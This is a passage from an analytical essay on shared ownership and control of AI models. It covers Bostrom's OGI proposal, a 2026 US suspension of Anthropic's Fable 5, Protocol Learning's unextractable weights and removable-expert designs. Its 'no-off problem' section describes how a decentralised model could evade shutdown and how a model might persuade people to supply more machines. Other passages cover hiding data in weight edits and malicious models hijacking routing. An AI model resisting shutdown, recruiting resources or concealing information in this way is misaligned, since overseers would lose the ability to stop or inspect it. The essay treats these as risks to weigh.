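The company's veto is the weaker one when the state wants something from it. As Bostrom points out, the Defense Production Act lets the US government force companies to disclose what their products can do and to fill its orders first. Refusing the government can also hurt a company. After contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate the company a supply-chain risk.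 The government generally keeps this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A judge paused it in one case, but an appeals court refused to suspend it in the other. A company thus has some legal protection that a government laboratory would lack, but it may have to go to court to get it.

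The double veto also protects people only against actions they want stopped. It does not help a foreign hospital or ministry that relies on a model and worries about losing it, because either the company or the host state can withdraw the model without the other's consent.

### Protection against the host state

Bostrom wants the host government to reassure investors by promising not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Leaders would repeat the promise from time to time and ideally write it into laws and treaties. The company could also borrow methods that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries, such as letting an overseas holding company own some of its intellectual property. It could lobby against nationalisation, and its wealthy shareholders would have their own reasons to help.

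The company could also keep data centres and copies of the weights in several countries. A host government that seized everything within its borders would then get only part of the company, and other governments could seize what was in their own territory if the host broke its promises.

The most unusual protection is a shared kill switch. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres in the host state, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop the data centres. No single government could therefore sabotage the project, but a large majority could halt it until the host state respected the investors' rights.

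These measures would make seizure harder, but not impossible. A government that controls a data centre can try to remove the switch, and stopping the machines would not give the owners their property back. The promises also cover only ownership and profits, leaving the host state free to decide who may use the model. Bostrom expects that a host government may restrict sales of its best AI abroad, and perhaps even at home, because of its military value. He answers that foreign investors would at least keep a share of the profits and some say through their votes. A year after he wrote, the US government restricted access to two models in much this way.

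### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against requests for help with hacking and other dangerous work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Formally, Commerce had required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

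The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

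Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

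The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and a user sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce might reply that distillation gives users much of what the weights would. The essay counters that the same rules exempt compiled software, although engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The firm Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

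The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with the partners' and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations, News Anyway reported, so foreign organisations did not regain access immediately. Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had pledged to address the security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland reported.

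Foreign customers' open sessions with Fable 5 ended in an error, requests from their own software failed, and new sessions ran on an older model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The practical harm was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

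The order did not take away anyone's shares. Anthropic kept its models and its other business, and had announced eleven days earlier that it had filed for a stock-market listing. The government could have issued the order without breaking any of the promises that Bostrom asks of a host state. A foreign government that owned a tenth of the company would have kept a very valuable stake but had no access to the company's best model.

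Most of his other protections would not have helped much. Moving data centres abroad would not have avoided the order, which applied to foreigners everywhere. Storing weights abroad would help more, because another government could seize them and run the model. But the United States probably has firmer legal grounds for stopping a company from sending weights abroad than for stopping foreigners from using a chatbot. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

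A shared kill switch would have been of little use in the first two weeks, when Americans had lost the models too. It would have been a stronger threat after 26 June, when selected American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. But using the switch would also have cut off Anthropic's older models, which foreign customers could still use.

Spreading money across several companies does little to protect investors' access if the companies share a host state. During the same weeks, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. He added that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. One department can therefore use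 the host state's veto by private letter and without notice.

In OGI's defense, the government backed down in less than three weeks, after talks with a company that had a great deal of money at stake. It is unclear how much the money mattered, because Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the reversal mainly to Anthropic easing officials' worries about the safeguards. In online discussion of the paper, a reader had objected that foreigners could no longer trust any American guarantee. Bostrom replied that they still buy American assets in large amounts, so they may trust the country's financial promises more than its other promises. The events of June fit that reply quite well. They suggest that OGI could work for a government that wants a share of the income from AI, but that one wanting dependable access would need a treaty guaranteeing it or its own copy of the AI.

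### Founders, voters and people who cannot invest

OGI would leave the founders and early investors of AI companies with enormous fortunes. Some critics object that these people have made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI, and that rewarding them encourages others to do the same. Bostrom replied in the same discussion that the economy rarely rewards people according to their effect on such risks, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned under the existing rules. Blame might be a better response than confiscation. He would also accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes or capital gains above a trillion dollars, if the total rate stayed well below 100 per cent. Such taxes address the complaint about fairness better than the one about incentives, because a founder who expects to keep even a third of a trillion dollars still has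 a strong reason to speed up AI.

Votes could be even more concentrated than profits. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp might issue several classes of share, all with a claim on profits but with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the company could reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allot the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 0.1% of the profits but outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative and that both votes and profits should ideally be widely spread. But he also proposes special shares as one way to persuade founders to let the public invest, since many founders fear losing control.

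Even ordinary shares concentrate votes, because most small investors buy them through funds. Bostrom cites an estimate that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many people. The comparison is generous to the asset managers, because their clients can move their money elsewhere but do not elect the people who cast the votes.

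Bostrom calls it unfortunate that people too poor to buy shares would have almost no influence, but says they would probably have even less under an American government project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them, he adds. He also compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. An American state project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nobody else would have any. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread the gains further.

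The comparison supports him on income, although his estimate covers all the world's shares together, and a single company whose founders kept large stakes would be more unequal. It supports him much less on votes, since a company with shares that carry 1,000 votes each could easily be more unequal than his American state project. Buying shares on behalf of the poor would help, but the governments of the poorest countries have the least money to buy them.

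## Contributors training a model that none of them can copy

Shareholders in an AI company can lose access to its models overnight, while members who receive copies of the weights can pass them on to anyone. Protocol Learning is meant to avoid both problems. Contributors use their own machines to train a model together over the internet. Each gains a lasting claim to use the model but only ever holds a piece of it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) introduced the idea. Long works at Pluralis Research, which is building such networks.

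### The case for Protocol Learning

Long starts from the cost of training. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model have to earn the money back, and most do so by keeping the weights private and charging for access. Some give the weights away, but he thinks this cannot last, because free models attract users but do not bring in money for the next training run. Volunteers cannot supply enough computing power. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing network, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) in March 2020, when more than two million devices were helping to study the coronavirus. Meta alone planned to own chips capable of about 350 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024.

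Paying people for their computing power attracts far more of it. Bitcoin pays people who run machines for its network, and in 2022 these machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, about seventy times what Meta's chips would need. Long concludes that a network that paid its contributors could train larger models than any company. The comparison is stronger evidence that payment attracts computing power than that enough suitable hardware exists, because most Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot train a model.

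Contributors to such a network would earn credentials in proportion to the computing they did. Anyone using the finished model would need credentials, which contributors could use themselves or transfer to customers. Contributors would therefore use their machines to train the models they expected to be most valuable, and those with the cheapest electricity and hardware would earn the most. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* describes this form of ownership as a technical property that "does not rely on contracts or external enforcement".

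The main attraction for governments and companies that want to hold AI jointly is that their access would not depend on one host. In June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users with only a letter to the company. Credential holders would send their requests to a network with machines in many countries, so no government could stop the model with a single letter. A small country could join by contributing whatever computing power it had, without negotiating a quota or building a frontier data centre. Governments could still forbid people within their borders to take part, and the United States could restrict chip sales.

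Credentials are worth something only if nobody can run the model without them. A data centre can serve a finished model more cheaply than scattered machines can, so a contributor who obtained all the weights could undercut the network. Nobody would then have a reason to buy credentials or to supply computing power for the next model. Long therefore requires that no contributor or group of contributors can extract a usable model with less computing power than it takes to train one from scratch. Pluralis' *A Third Path* explains that such a model could be open and still make money. Its code and data could be public because nobody would have the full weights.

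### How old pieces stop fitting

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) describes a way for contributors to train a model that none of them can copy. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies lists of numbers by matrices (grids of numbers) and passes the results on. The system splits the stack into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers, and gives each machine one stage. Several machines hold each stage, so the model keeps running if one drops out.

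Splitting the model is not enough. An attacker could hold the first stage today, leave, rejoin under another name and receive the second stage tomorrow, and so on until it had them all. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant pretends to be many. The defence is to keep changing the pieces:

1. The machine holding one stage generates a random matrix *M* and its inverse *M*<sup>−1</sup>, the matrix that undoes *M*.
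2. It multiplies the last matrix of its own stage by *M*, and the machine holding the next stage multiplies its first matrix by *M*<sup>−1</sup>.
3. When numbers pass from one stage to the next, *M* and *M*<sup>−1</sup> cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before.
4. Both machines delete *M* and *M*<sup>−1</sup>. The network repeats the procedure with a new matrix, for example every thirty seconds.

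An example with single numbers shows why old pieces stop working with newer ones. Suppose the first stage multiplies by 6 and the second by 2, for a product of 12. A transform of 3 changes these numbers to 18 and 2/3, and a further transform of 5 changes them to 90 and 2/15. Both new pairs still give 12, but an attacker who kept the 18 and later obtained the 2/15 would get 2.4.

To repair the mismatch between two pieces of the model taken at different steps, an attacker needs the matrices that separate them. Between consecutive steps there is only one, and a participant that held neighbouring stages at both steps would have seen it, so newcomers must wait two steps, or about a minute, before they receive a stage. After a longer gap, several matrices separate the pieces, and the attacker has seen only the last. In a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B, each matrix has more than four million entries,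 too many to guess.

Most language models also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. These tie each stage to the neighbours on both sides, so an attacker needs every stage from nearly the same moment. Without skip connections, the attacker could collect neighbouring stages one pair at a time, and only the two stages in each pair would need to come from nearly the same moment.

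### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, models with about half a billion and one billion weights. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. At lower numerical precision, which saves memory, rounding errors built up and eventually ruined the models. The team solved this by applying the transforms to a high-precision copy of each stage kept on disk.

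At one transform every thirty seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days. But a year of transforms would probably do little harm, because the team used orthogonal matrices, which rotate lists of numbers without stretching them. This means the possible error grows in proportion to the number of transforms, rather than exponentially as it would with most other matrices.

The transforms made Llama 3.2 1B about 3 per cent slower to answer, and increased bandwidth use by 0.1 per cent and graphics processor memory use by 10 per cent. The 3 per cent figure may be too high. The team reports that each transform takes about 0.05 seconds, which is less than 0.2 per cent of thirty seconds.

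The training results come from three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million weights. The transforms added 1.6 per cent to the training time and left the models' final accuracy almost unchanged. These runs used Muon, one of several procedures for adjusting weights during training. The transform method does not work with the widely used Adam procedure, because Adam keeps a record of past adjustments that the network cannot update when it applies a new matrix.

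The team also tried to rebuild a working model from every layer of a Llama 3.2 1B model, with a mismatch at every boundary between layers. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens (short pieces of text) needed to reach that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80 per cent. Stolen pieces would therefore save an attacker some work, but if the original training cost $100 million, the attacker would still have to spend about $60 million. It is unclear whether this holds for larger models trained for longer, since the team's run from scratch used only about 20 billion tokens.

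An attacker can use a much easier method if the same text passes through the model at two different times. The numbers that pass between two stages then differ only by the missing matrices, which the attacker can often work out with ordinary algebra. Long and colleagues reply that a large network sends inputs to machines at random, so an attacker would rarely see the same input twice. They also argue that monitoring would catch an attacker who instead fed false numbers into the network. They do not report tests of either defence.

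### An attacker with one machine in a thousand

The paper also estimates how likely an attacker is to collect a complete set of matching pieces. Suppose the model has *S* = 20 stages, *R* = 50 machines hold each stage, and the attacker controls a share *p* = 0.001 of all machines. The estimate assumes the network reassigns machines at random at every step.

Without transforms, the attacker needs to hold each stage only once, at any time. Its chance of having held a particular stage after *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*RT*</sup>, so its chance of having held all of them is [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*RT*</sup>]<sup>*S*</sup>. This is only about 0.01 per cent after 20 steps, but 50 per cent after 68 and 99 per cent after 150. The approximation (*pRT*)<sup>*S*</sup> works only while *pRT* is small, and it greatly overstates the danger after 20 steps, when it reaches one. Using the exact formula hardly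 changes the conclusion, because 150 steps of thirty seconds take an hour and a quarter.

With transforms and skip connections, the attacker needs all twenty stages within three consecutive steps. The chance of this is about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)<sup>*S*</sup>. Since 3*pR* is 0.15, the chance for each group of three steps is 0.15<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. A year contains about a million 30-second steps, so the attacker's chance over a year is about one in 29 billion.

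The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share of the network grows. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3*pR* below about 0.2. With 50 machines per stage, this means that no attacker may control more than about 0.13 per cent of the network. An attacker with 1 per cent would have an even chance of success in under an hour. The network could slow such an attacker by leaving machines in the same stage and by favouring the newcomers that have waited longest, but the defence basically depends on every participant, and every group working together, having only a tiny share of the network.

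### Four large members

In a consortium of a few governments or companies, no member's share is tiny. Suppose A, B, C and D supply 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of the machines, matching their votes, and the network assigns the machines to stages at random. With 50 machines per stage, D has only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing any given stage, so it has a 90 per cent chance of holding all twenty stages at the first allocation. The transforms do not prevent this, because pieces from the same moment fit together.

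Keeping fewer copies of each stage makes a full set harder to collect, but still does not protect the model from the larger members. The last column of the table shows how long each member would need to have a 50% chance of collecting a full set if only one machine held each stage.

| Member | Share of machines | Chance of a full set at once, 50 machines per stage | Time to an even chance, one machine per stage |
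|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Almost 100% | About a quarter of an hour |
| B | 25% | Almost 100% | About two weeks |
| C | 20% | 99.97% | Just over a year |
| D | 10% | 90% | More than 100,000 years |

With only one machine per stage, a single breakdown would also stop the model.

Four members who know one another do not need random assignment. They could cut the model into four stages and permanently give each member one, an option that Long and colleagues mention. No member could then collect the other stages by waiting, and none could rejoin under a false name. The transforms would still give some protection against outsiders, because a spy who stole A's stage in January and B's in March could not simply join them. The spy might still manage it if a member helped by sending the same text through the model in both months.

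Fixed stages would let any member stop the model by withholding its own stage. D, with 10 per cent of the votes, could halt it as easily as A could. A, B and C could also combine their stages, which would give them three quarters of the model, all from the same moment, and retrain only D's quarter. Long and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could fill a gap in this way, but they did not measure how much training this would take. It might be far less than 60 per cent of the original training, since that figure comes from a model with a mismatch at every layer.

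The members could remove D's veto by keeping spare copies. They might cut the model into six stages and give each stage to a different pair of members, so that every member held three. The model would keep running if any one member left, and no two members could copy it, because they would lack the stage held by the other two. But any three members could copy it. This is unavoidable, because any three members who can run the model without the fourth must hold all of it between them. Threshold schemes for cryptographic keys involve the same choice.

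### The company's own networks

Pluralis is building a business on unextractable models, so it benefits if people believe these models work. Fortune (2025) reported that the company raised $7.6 million before it had a product, in a round led by the venture capital firms CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. The investors received equity and a right to a share of any cryptocurrency the company might issue. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, examined the paper by Long and colleagues before the conference published it in 2025, but reviewers seldom repeat experiments. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has tried to break the method. The team ran its tests on single machines and did not include attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware.

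The company has shown that it can train models over the internet. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. The first, in September 2025, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors to produce a model with 7.5 billion weights. The second, in May 2026, trained a model with about 8.6 billion weights on 532 billion tokens. The third, in September 2026, tested new software on a model with 13 billion weights. It is unclear whether any of these runs used unextractable weights.

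These runs are very small by frontier standards. The May run took roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thirtieth of the limit MAGIC would impose on everyone outside its own institution and less than a thirty-thousandth of MacAskill's. According to Pluralis' dashboard, the network's total computing power was about that of thirty H100 chips. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a comparable data centre.

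The dashboard also showed that Pluralis supplied 92 per cent of the computing power and outside contributors only 8 per cent. Unextractable weights would not have stopped a participant of that size from obtaining the model. The figures suggest that outside contributors have not yet rushed to supply machines, although their response to the prospect of earning credentials from a small experimental model may be a poor guide to what they would do for a valuable one.

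Larger decentralised models exist, but many were trained in ways that let participants copy them. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) cites a model with 72 billion weights, trained on independently owned computers. According to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a post by another company in the field, most decentralised projects so far, including Covenant-72B, have given every participant the full model. After 36 interviews, the Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

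### The no-off problem

A few people can stop an ordinary company's model by cutting the power to its data centres. A model spread over thousands of strangers' machines keeps running as long as enough of those machines stay online. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

The spare copies that keep the model reliable also make it hard to stop. With twenty stages and fifty machines per stage, the model can run as long as one machine per stage still works. If nine tenths of the machines, chosen at random, shut down at once, there is a 90 per cent chance that every stage still has a working machine. New machines could then join to replace those that shut down. Authorities could stop the model by shutting down all fifty machines that held one stage, but they would have to find them, and the network hides which machine holds which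 stage.

Contributors would also have financial reasons to keep contributing. Those who left would lose income, and potential newcomers would forgo it by not joining. Long adds that a model able to influence people could persuade them to supply more machines. The model would not need to be conscious or have its own goals to do this, since its trainers might have designed it to.

Outsiders might be able to sabotage a dangerous model while it is still in training. A network that pays for computing work has to check that contributors did it. One method is to take a deposit from each contributor, recompute a sample of the work, and destroy the deposit of anyone who cheated. A government could join repeatedly, submit false work and lose its deposits until it had ruined the training run. This would fail if the network could check all work almost perfectly with little extra computing, and Long suggests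 that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left. Better protection against cheating would therefore make the network harder to stop. False work would not stop a finished model, because it is no longer being trained.

### Whether decentralisation lowers the overall risk

Long still argues that Protocol Learning would be safer overall than leaving frontier models to a few companies. He expects it to spread power. If most schools use AI tutors built on a handful of models, the companies that own those models will influence what children believe, and the public cannot see how the companies trained them. Under Protocol Learning, the training data would be public and contributors would share control. Smaller countries could help design the models they depend on, instead of living with rules made elsewhere. Companies would also have less reason to race one another once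 the pooled network was larger than any of them.

These benefits depend on ownership remaining widely spread. Contributors receive credentials according to the computing power they provide, so the largest owners of chips would receive the most, and they could buy more from other contributors. Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence but does not propose voting rules to limit that influence.

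He also goes too far in claiming that public code and data would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. He warns elsewhere in the paper that malicious contributors could change a model's behaviour by submitting false work, and developers cannot predict everything a model will do from its training data. Long and colleagues weaken the claim further in the later paper, where they acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements.

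His argument about safeguards is more convincing. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to help with dangerous requests, whereas contributors to a network would have to agree on such a change. This is a clear advantage over releasing the weights openly, but not much of one over a company that keeps its weights secret. Distillation would remain possible in both cases.

Long does not estimate how likely any of these harms are, so his conclusion rests on judgement. Governments could later reduce a company's power with competition law or regulation, but they might have no way to correct a dangerous model that nobody could stop. People who think such a model is at all likely have good reason to reject the trade, while those who worry more about a few companies controlling AI may accept it.

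A closed consortium of four members with fixed stages would not have the no-off problem, since any of them could stop the model. But it would lack most of the benefits Long expects, because the members could keep their data and methods secret and nobody else could join by supplying computing power.

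## Contributors who keep parts they can take back

In Protocol Learning, a member's stage is an arbitrary slice of the model, so a member that leaves takes nothing useful with it. A consortium can instead have each member train its own part of the system on its own data. The parts work together, and a member can refuse a particular use of its part or remove the part altogether.

This design is attractive because the other members cannot outvote a member on the use of its own contribution. D, with 10 per cent of the votes, may lose every decision about a jointly trained model. But if D had trained a separate part on its hospital records, it could let doctors use that part and refuse insurers. Its refusal would also do less damage than a veto, since the others would lose only D's part, whereas a member that withholds a stage stops the whole model. The members would need to agree on less, because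 A could run the system with D's part while B ran it without that part.

Keeping parts separate may also encourage owners to contribute data they would otherwise withhold. Privacy law often prevents hospitals and banks from handing over records, and a data licence may forbid commercial use or expire after some years. An owner risks less by joining if it can keep its data on its own systems and later take back the part of the model trained on them. The other members also have a reason to treat the owner well, because they know it can leave.

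### Why an ordinary model cannot give data back

During ordinary training, each batch of text slightly changes almost every weight, and each change depends on all the changes before it. By the end, no weight belongs to any one contributor. The only sure way to remove a member's data is to retrain the model without it, which for a $100 million model could cost nearly $100 million more. O'Hare notes in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) that federated learning, in which members keep their data on their own systems and exchange only updates to the weights, has the same drawback.

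Machine unlearning, a cheaper alternative, usually means a short extra round of training that makes the model stop reproducing chosen material. It changes the weights very little, which is a weakness because operators often store a finished model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *QUAIL* (2026) found that this step, called quantization, can undo the unlearning. In some settings, more than 80 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back.

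Suppose the low-precision version allows only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning has changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.31, quantization rounds both values to 0.3, and the change disappears. In QUAIL's experiments with four-bit weights, which can take only sixteen values, more than 99.9 per cent of the weights rounded to the same value as before the unlearning.

Newer methods may do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning method largely survived quantization to eight and four bits. But a departing member would still find it hard to know whether its data was gone. Its former partners could show it a full-precision model that passed every test, then run a compressed version in which the knowledge had returned. They could also keep a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

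### FlexOlmo's removable experts

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built a model called FlexOlmo from which an operator can remove a contribution without unlearning. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues explain the method in *FlexOlmo* (2025):

1. Every member receives a copy of the same public model, trained only on public data.
2. The member duplicates the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights. It trains the duplicate, called an expert, on its own data and leaves everything else frozen.
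3. It also trains a short list of numbers that describes the kind of text its expert handles.
4. The members send in their experts and lists but not their data. In the merged model, a component called a router compares each piece of text with the lists and picks the four best-matching experts.
5. To remove a contribution, the operator deletes the expert and its list.

For an input *x*, each expert layer of the merged model computes *y* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …, where *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts the router did not pick. Deleting expert 2 removes the second term. The other experts were not trained on data from the member who contributed expert 2, so they need no unlearning.

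The team trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using 512 H100 chips for three days. It then trained seven experts on 50 billion tokens each, for news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The merged model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them at a time. The experiment tested the technique but not whether rivals would cooperate, because one team trained all the experts and the seven datasets mostly stood in for private data.

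The merged model's average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, about 24 per cent higher than the public model's 42.4. The abstract gives the improvement as 41 per cent, which these averages do not support. About half of the gain came from maths and code, which the public model could barely do.

Keeping the parts separate probably reduces performance somewhat. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much computing power, but 46.3 with the same amount.

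When the team removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The loss was probably small, because the public model scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model 80.7. Losing the maths expert could be much worse, because the full model scored 48.5 on maths, while the public model scored 8.2 and no other expert scored above 13.6 on its own.

An optional step after merging makes removal slightly less complete. It adjusts the router for all the experts together, using public texts that resemble each private collection. If one expert later leaves, the router's entries for the others still reflect its earlier presence. A consortium that wants complete removal could repeat the step after each departure, or skip it and accept a drop in the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

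A more serious problem is that whoever runs the merged model has every expert, so D's refusal to serve insurers depends on the operator obeying it. D could keep its expert on its own machines, but the model may need that expert in any of its 32 layers for every token, so each answer would require a great many exchanges over the internet.

### Pools of complete models

Contributors can also supply complete models. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers for language models they had already trained and received 61. They combined up to 32 of these, with an average of 5.3 billion weights each, in fourteen ways. Routing methods send each question to the model that seems likely to answer it best. Other methods have the models read and improve one another's answers, and others merge the models' weights into one model.

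The best combinations scored on average 15 per cent higher than the strongest conventional model in each of five fields. They also beat Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.4 times as many weights as all 32 models together. Most of the conventional and contributed models in this comparison were from 2024, and leading open models from 2026 did better on maths and other reasoning tasks.

Feng and colleagues point out that a contributor can refuse certain uses or withdraw its model from the pool, and that the others can then rebuild the system without it. With routing, this may take little more than deleting its entry. But the three methods that ranked highest all change the weights of the contributed models, by training them on answers the group has produced or judged or by searching for better weights together, so one contributor's influence spreads to the others' models. To remove it, the remaining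 contributors would have to repeat the process from the original models, which should still take much less computing than training a large model from scratch.

The team measured the effect of removing a model from a pool of four related models, one of which specialised in programming. Routing methods lost the most performance when the specialist was missing, and methods that blended the models more deeply lost less. In one case, a system without the specialist was asked to write a program that recognises any product of three prime numbers, and it wrote one that recognised only the number 30.

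Routing lets members leave easily, but it also makes the system easy to sabotage. When two of eight models were malicious, one routing method sent them more than 80 per cent of the questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Two methods that combined several models' answers showed no comparable drop. A consortium that chose routing so that members could leave easily would therefore need to screen each contribution carefully.

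The researchers assembled and ran all of these systems themselves, and they stress that their work "does not implement collective governance".

### Exactly reversible edits

O'Hare, of the consultancy DreamLab AI, proposes a method that makes withdrawal exact, but for a much simpler kind of system. The method is for organisations that apply the same published rule and have private evidence that the rule is sometimes wrong. One such rule is a European standard for electronic parts in spacecraft. It limits the voltage on a power transistor to 80 per cent of the part's rating or to a limit found in radiation tests, whichever is lower. For one transistor rated at 90 volts, the first limit is 72 volts. A test that NASA published found the part safe only up to 65 volts in one setting, and at no voltage in another. Firms keep many such results to themselves.

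The method writes the published rule into a small neural network and reserves part of the network for each organisation. Each organisation's software searches its private records for a correction of a fixed type, such as "reject this part above this voltage", and proposes it only if the evidence is strong enough. A neutral body converts the correction into weights, checks that the edit changes no decision about any other organisation's items, and writes it into the proposing organisation's part of the network. To withdraw the edit, the body resets those weights to their original values. This restores the network exactly, whereas adding an edit and later subtracting it can leave rounding errors.

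Organisations are not allowed to submit their own weights, because these could carry hidden information. O'Hare calculated that one freely written edit could hide 7,989 bits, about a kilobyte, without changing any decision. Organisations also do not vote on one another's corrections. In a pilot, they could veto a proposal that conflicted with their private records, but the vetoes revealed information about those records. After nine test proposals, one organisation estimated another's secret limit at 37, and the true value was 38.

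The main experiment used a network with only 79 parameters and three simulated organisations with 30 records each. With the edits, the network decided 96.6 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 91.7 per cent for the published rule. It also did at least as well as seven other methods, including federated learning and training on everyone's pooled records. If one organisation withdraws its edit, accuracy on its own items falls by about five percentage points on average, back to that of the published rule, and decisions about other items stay the same.

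This is weak evidence about larger systems. O'Hare generated the "true" rules from the same set of corrections that the method could express, which favoured the method. A test on real transistor records, using a network with 21,213 parameters, confirmed that edits and withdrawals worked exactly, but it did not test learning. O'Hare also concedes that a simple table of exceptions would make the same decisions as the edited rule.

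A further test, the most relevant to an AI consortium, placed the edits on top of a network that had learned from shared data. The edits raised the network's accuracy by 5.4 points, and each organisation could still withdraw its edit exactly. Ordinary private fine-tuning with ideal settings was about as accurate.

### What stays behind when a part leaves

All of these systems are small or narrow, and it is unclear whether the methods would work for a frontier model. FlexOlmo offers some encouraging evidence. Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a stronger public model trained on four trillion tokens. The combined model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a conventional model trained with the same computing power, but needed two and a half times as much computing power to answer.

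Members also depend on a shared base that none of them can withdraw. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on one-twentieth as many tokens as the public model, and it works only when attached to that model. In the four-expert version, the combined model scored 46.7 when the experts had trained alongside the frozen public model and 38.8 when they had not, barely above the public model's own score of 36.9. In the pool that Feng and colleagues assembled, 47 of the 61 models were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

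A departing member can keep using a base trained on public data, so such a base doesn't complicate withdrawal. But a consortium that wanted a frontier model might have to pool money and private data to train the base, and a member could not take those contributions back by removing its expert. The base would probably be the most expensive part of the system, and the members would still need to vote on how to use it.

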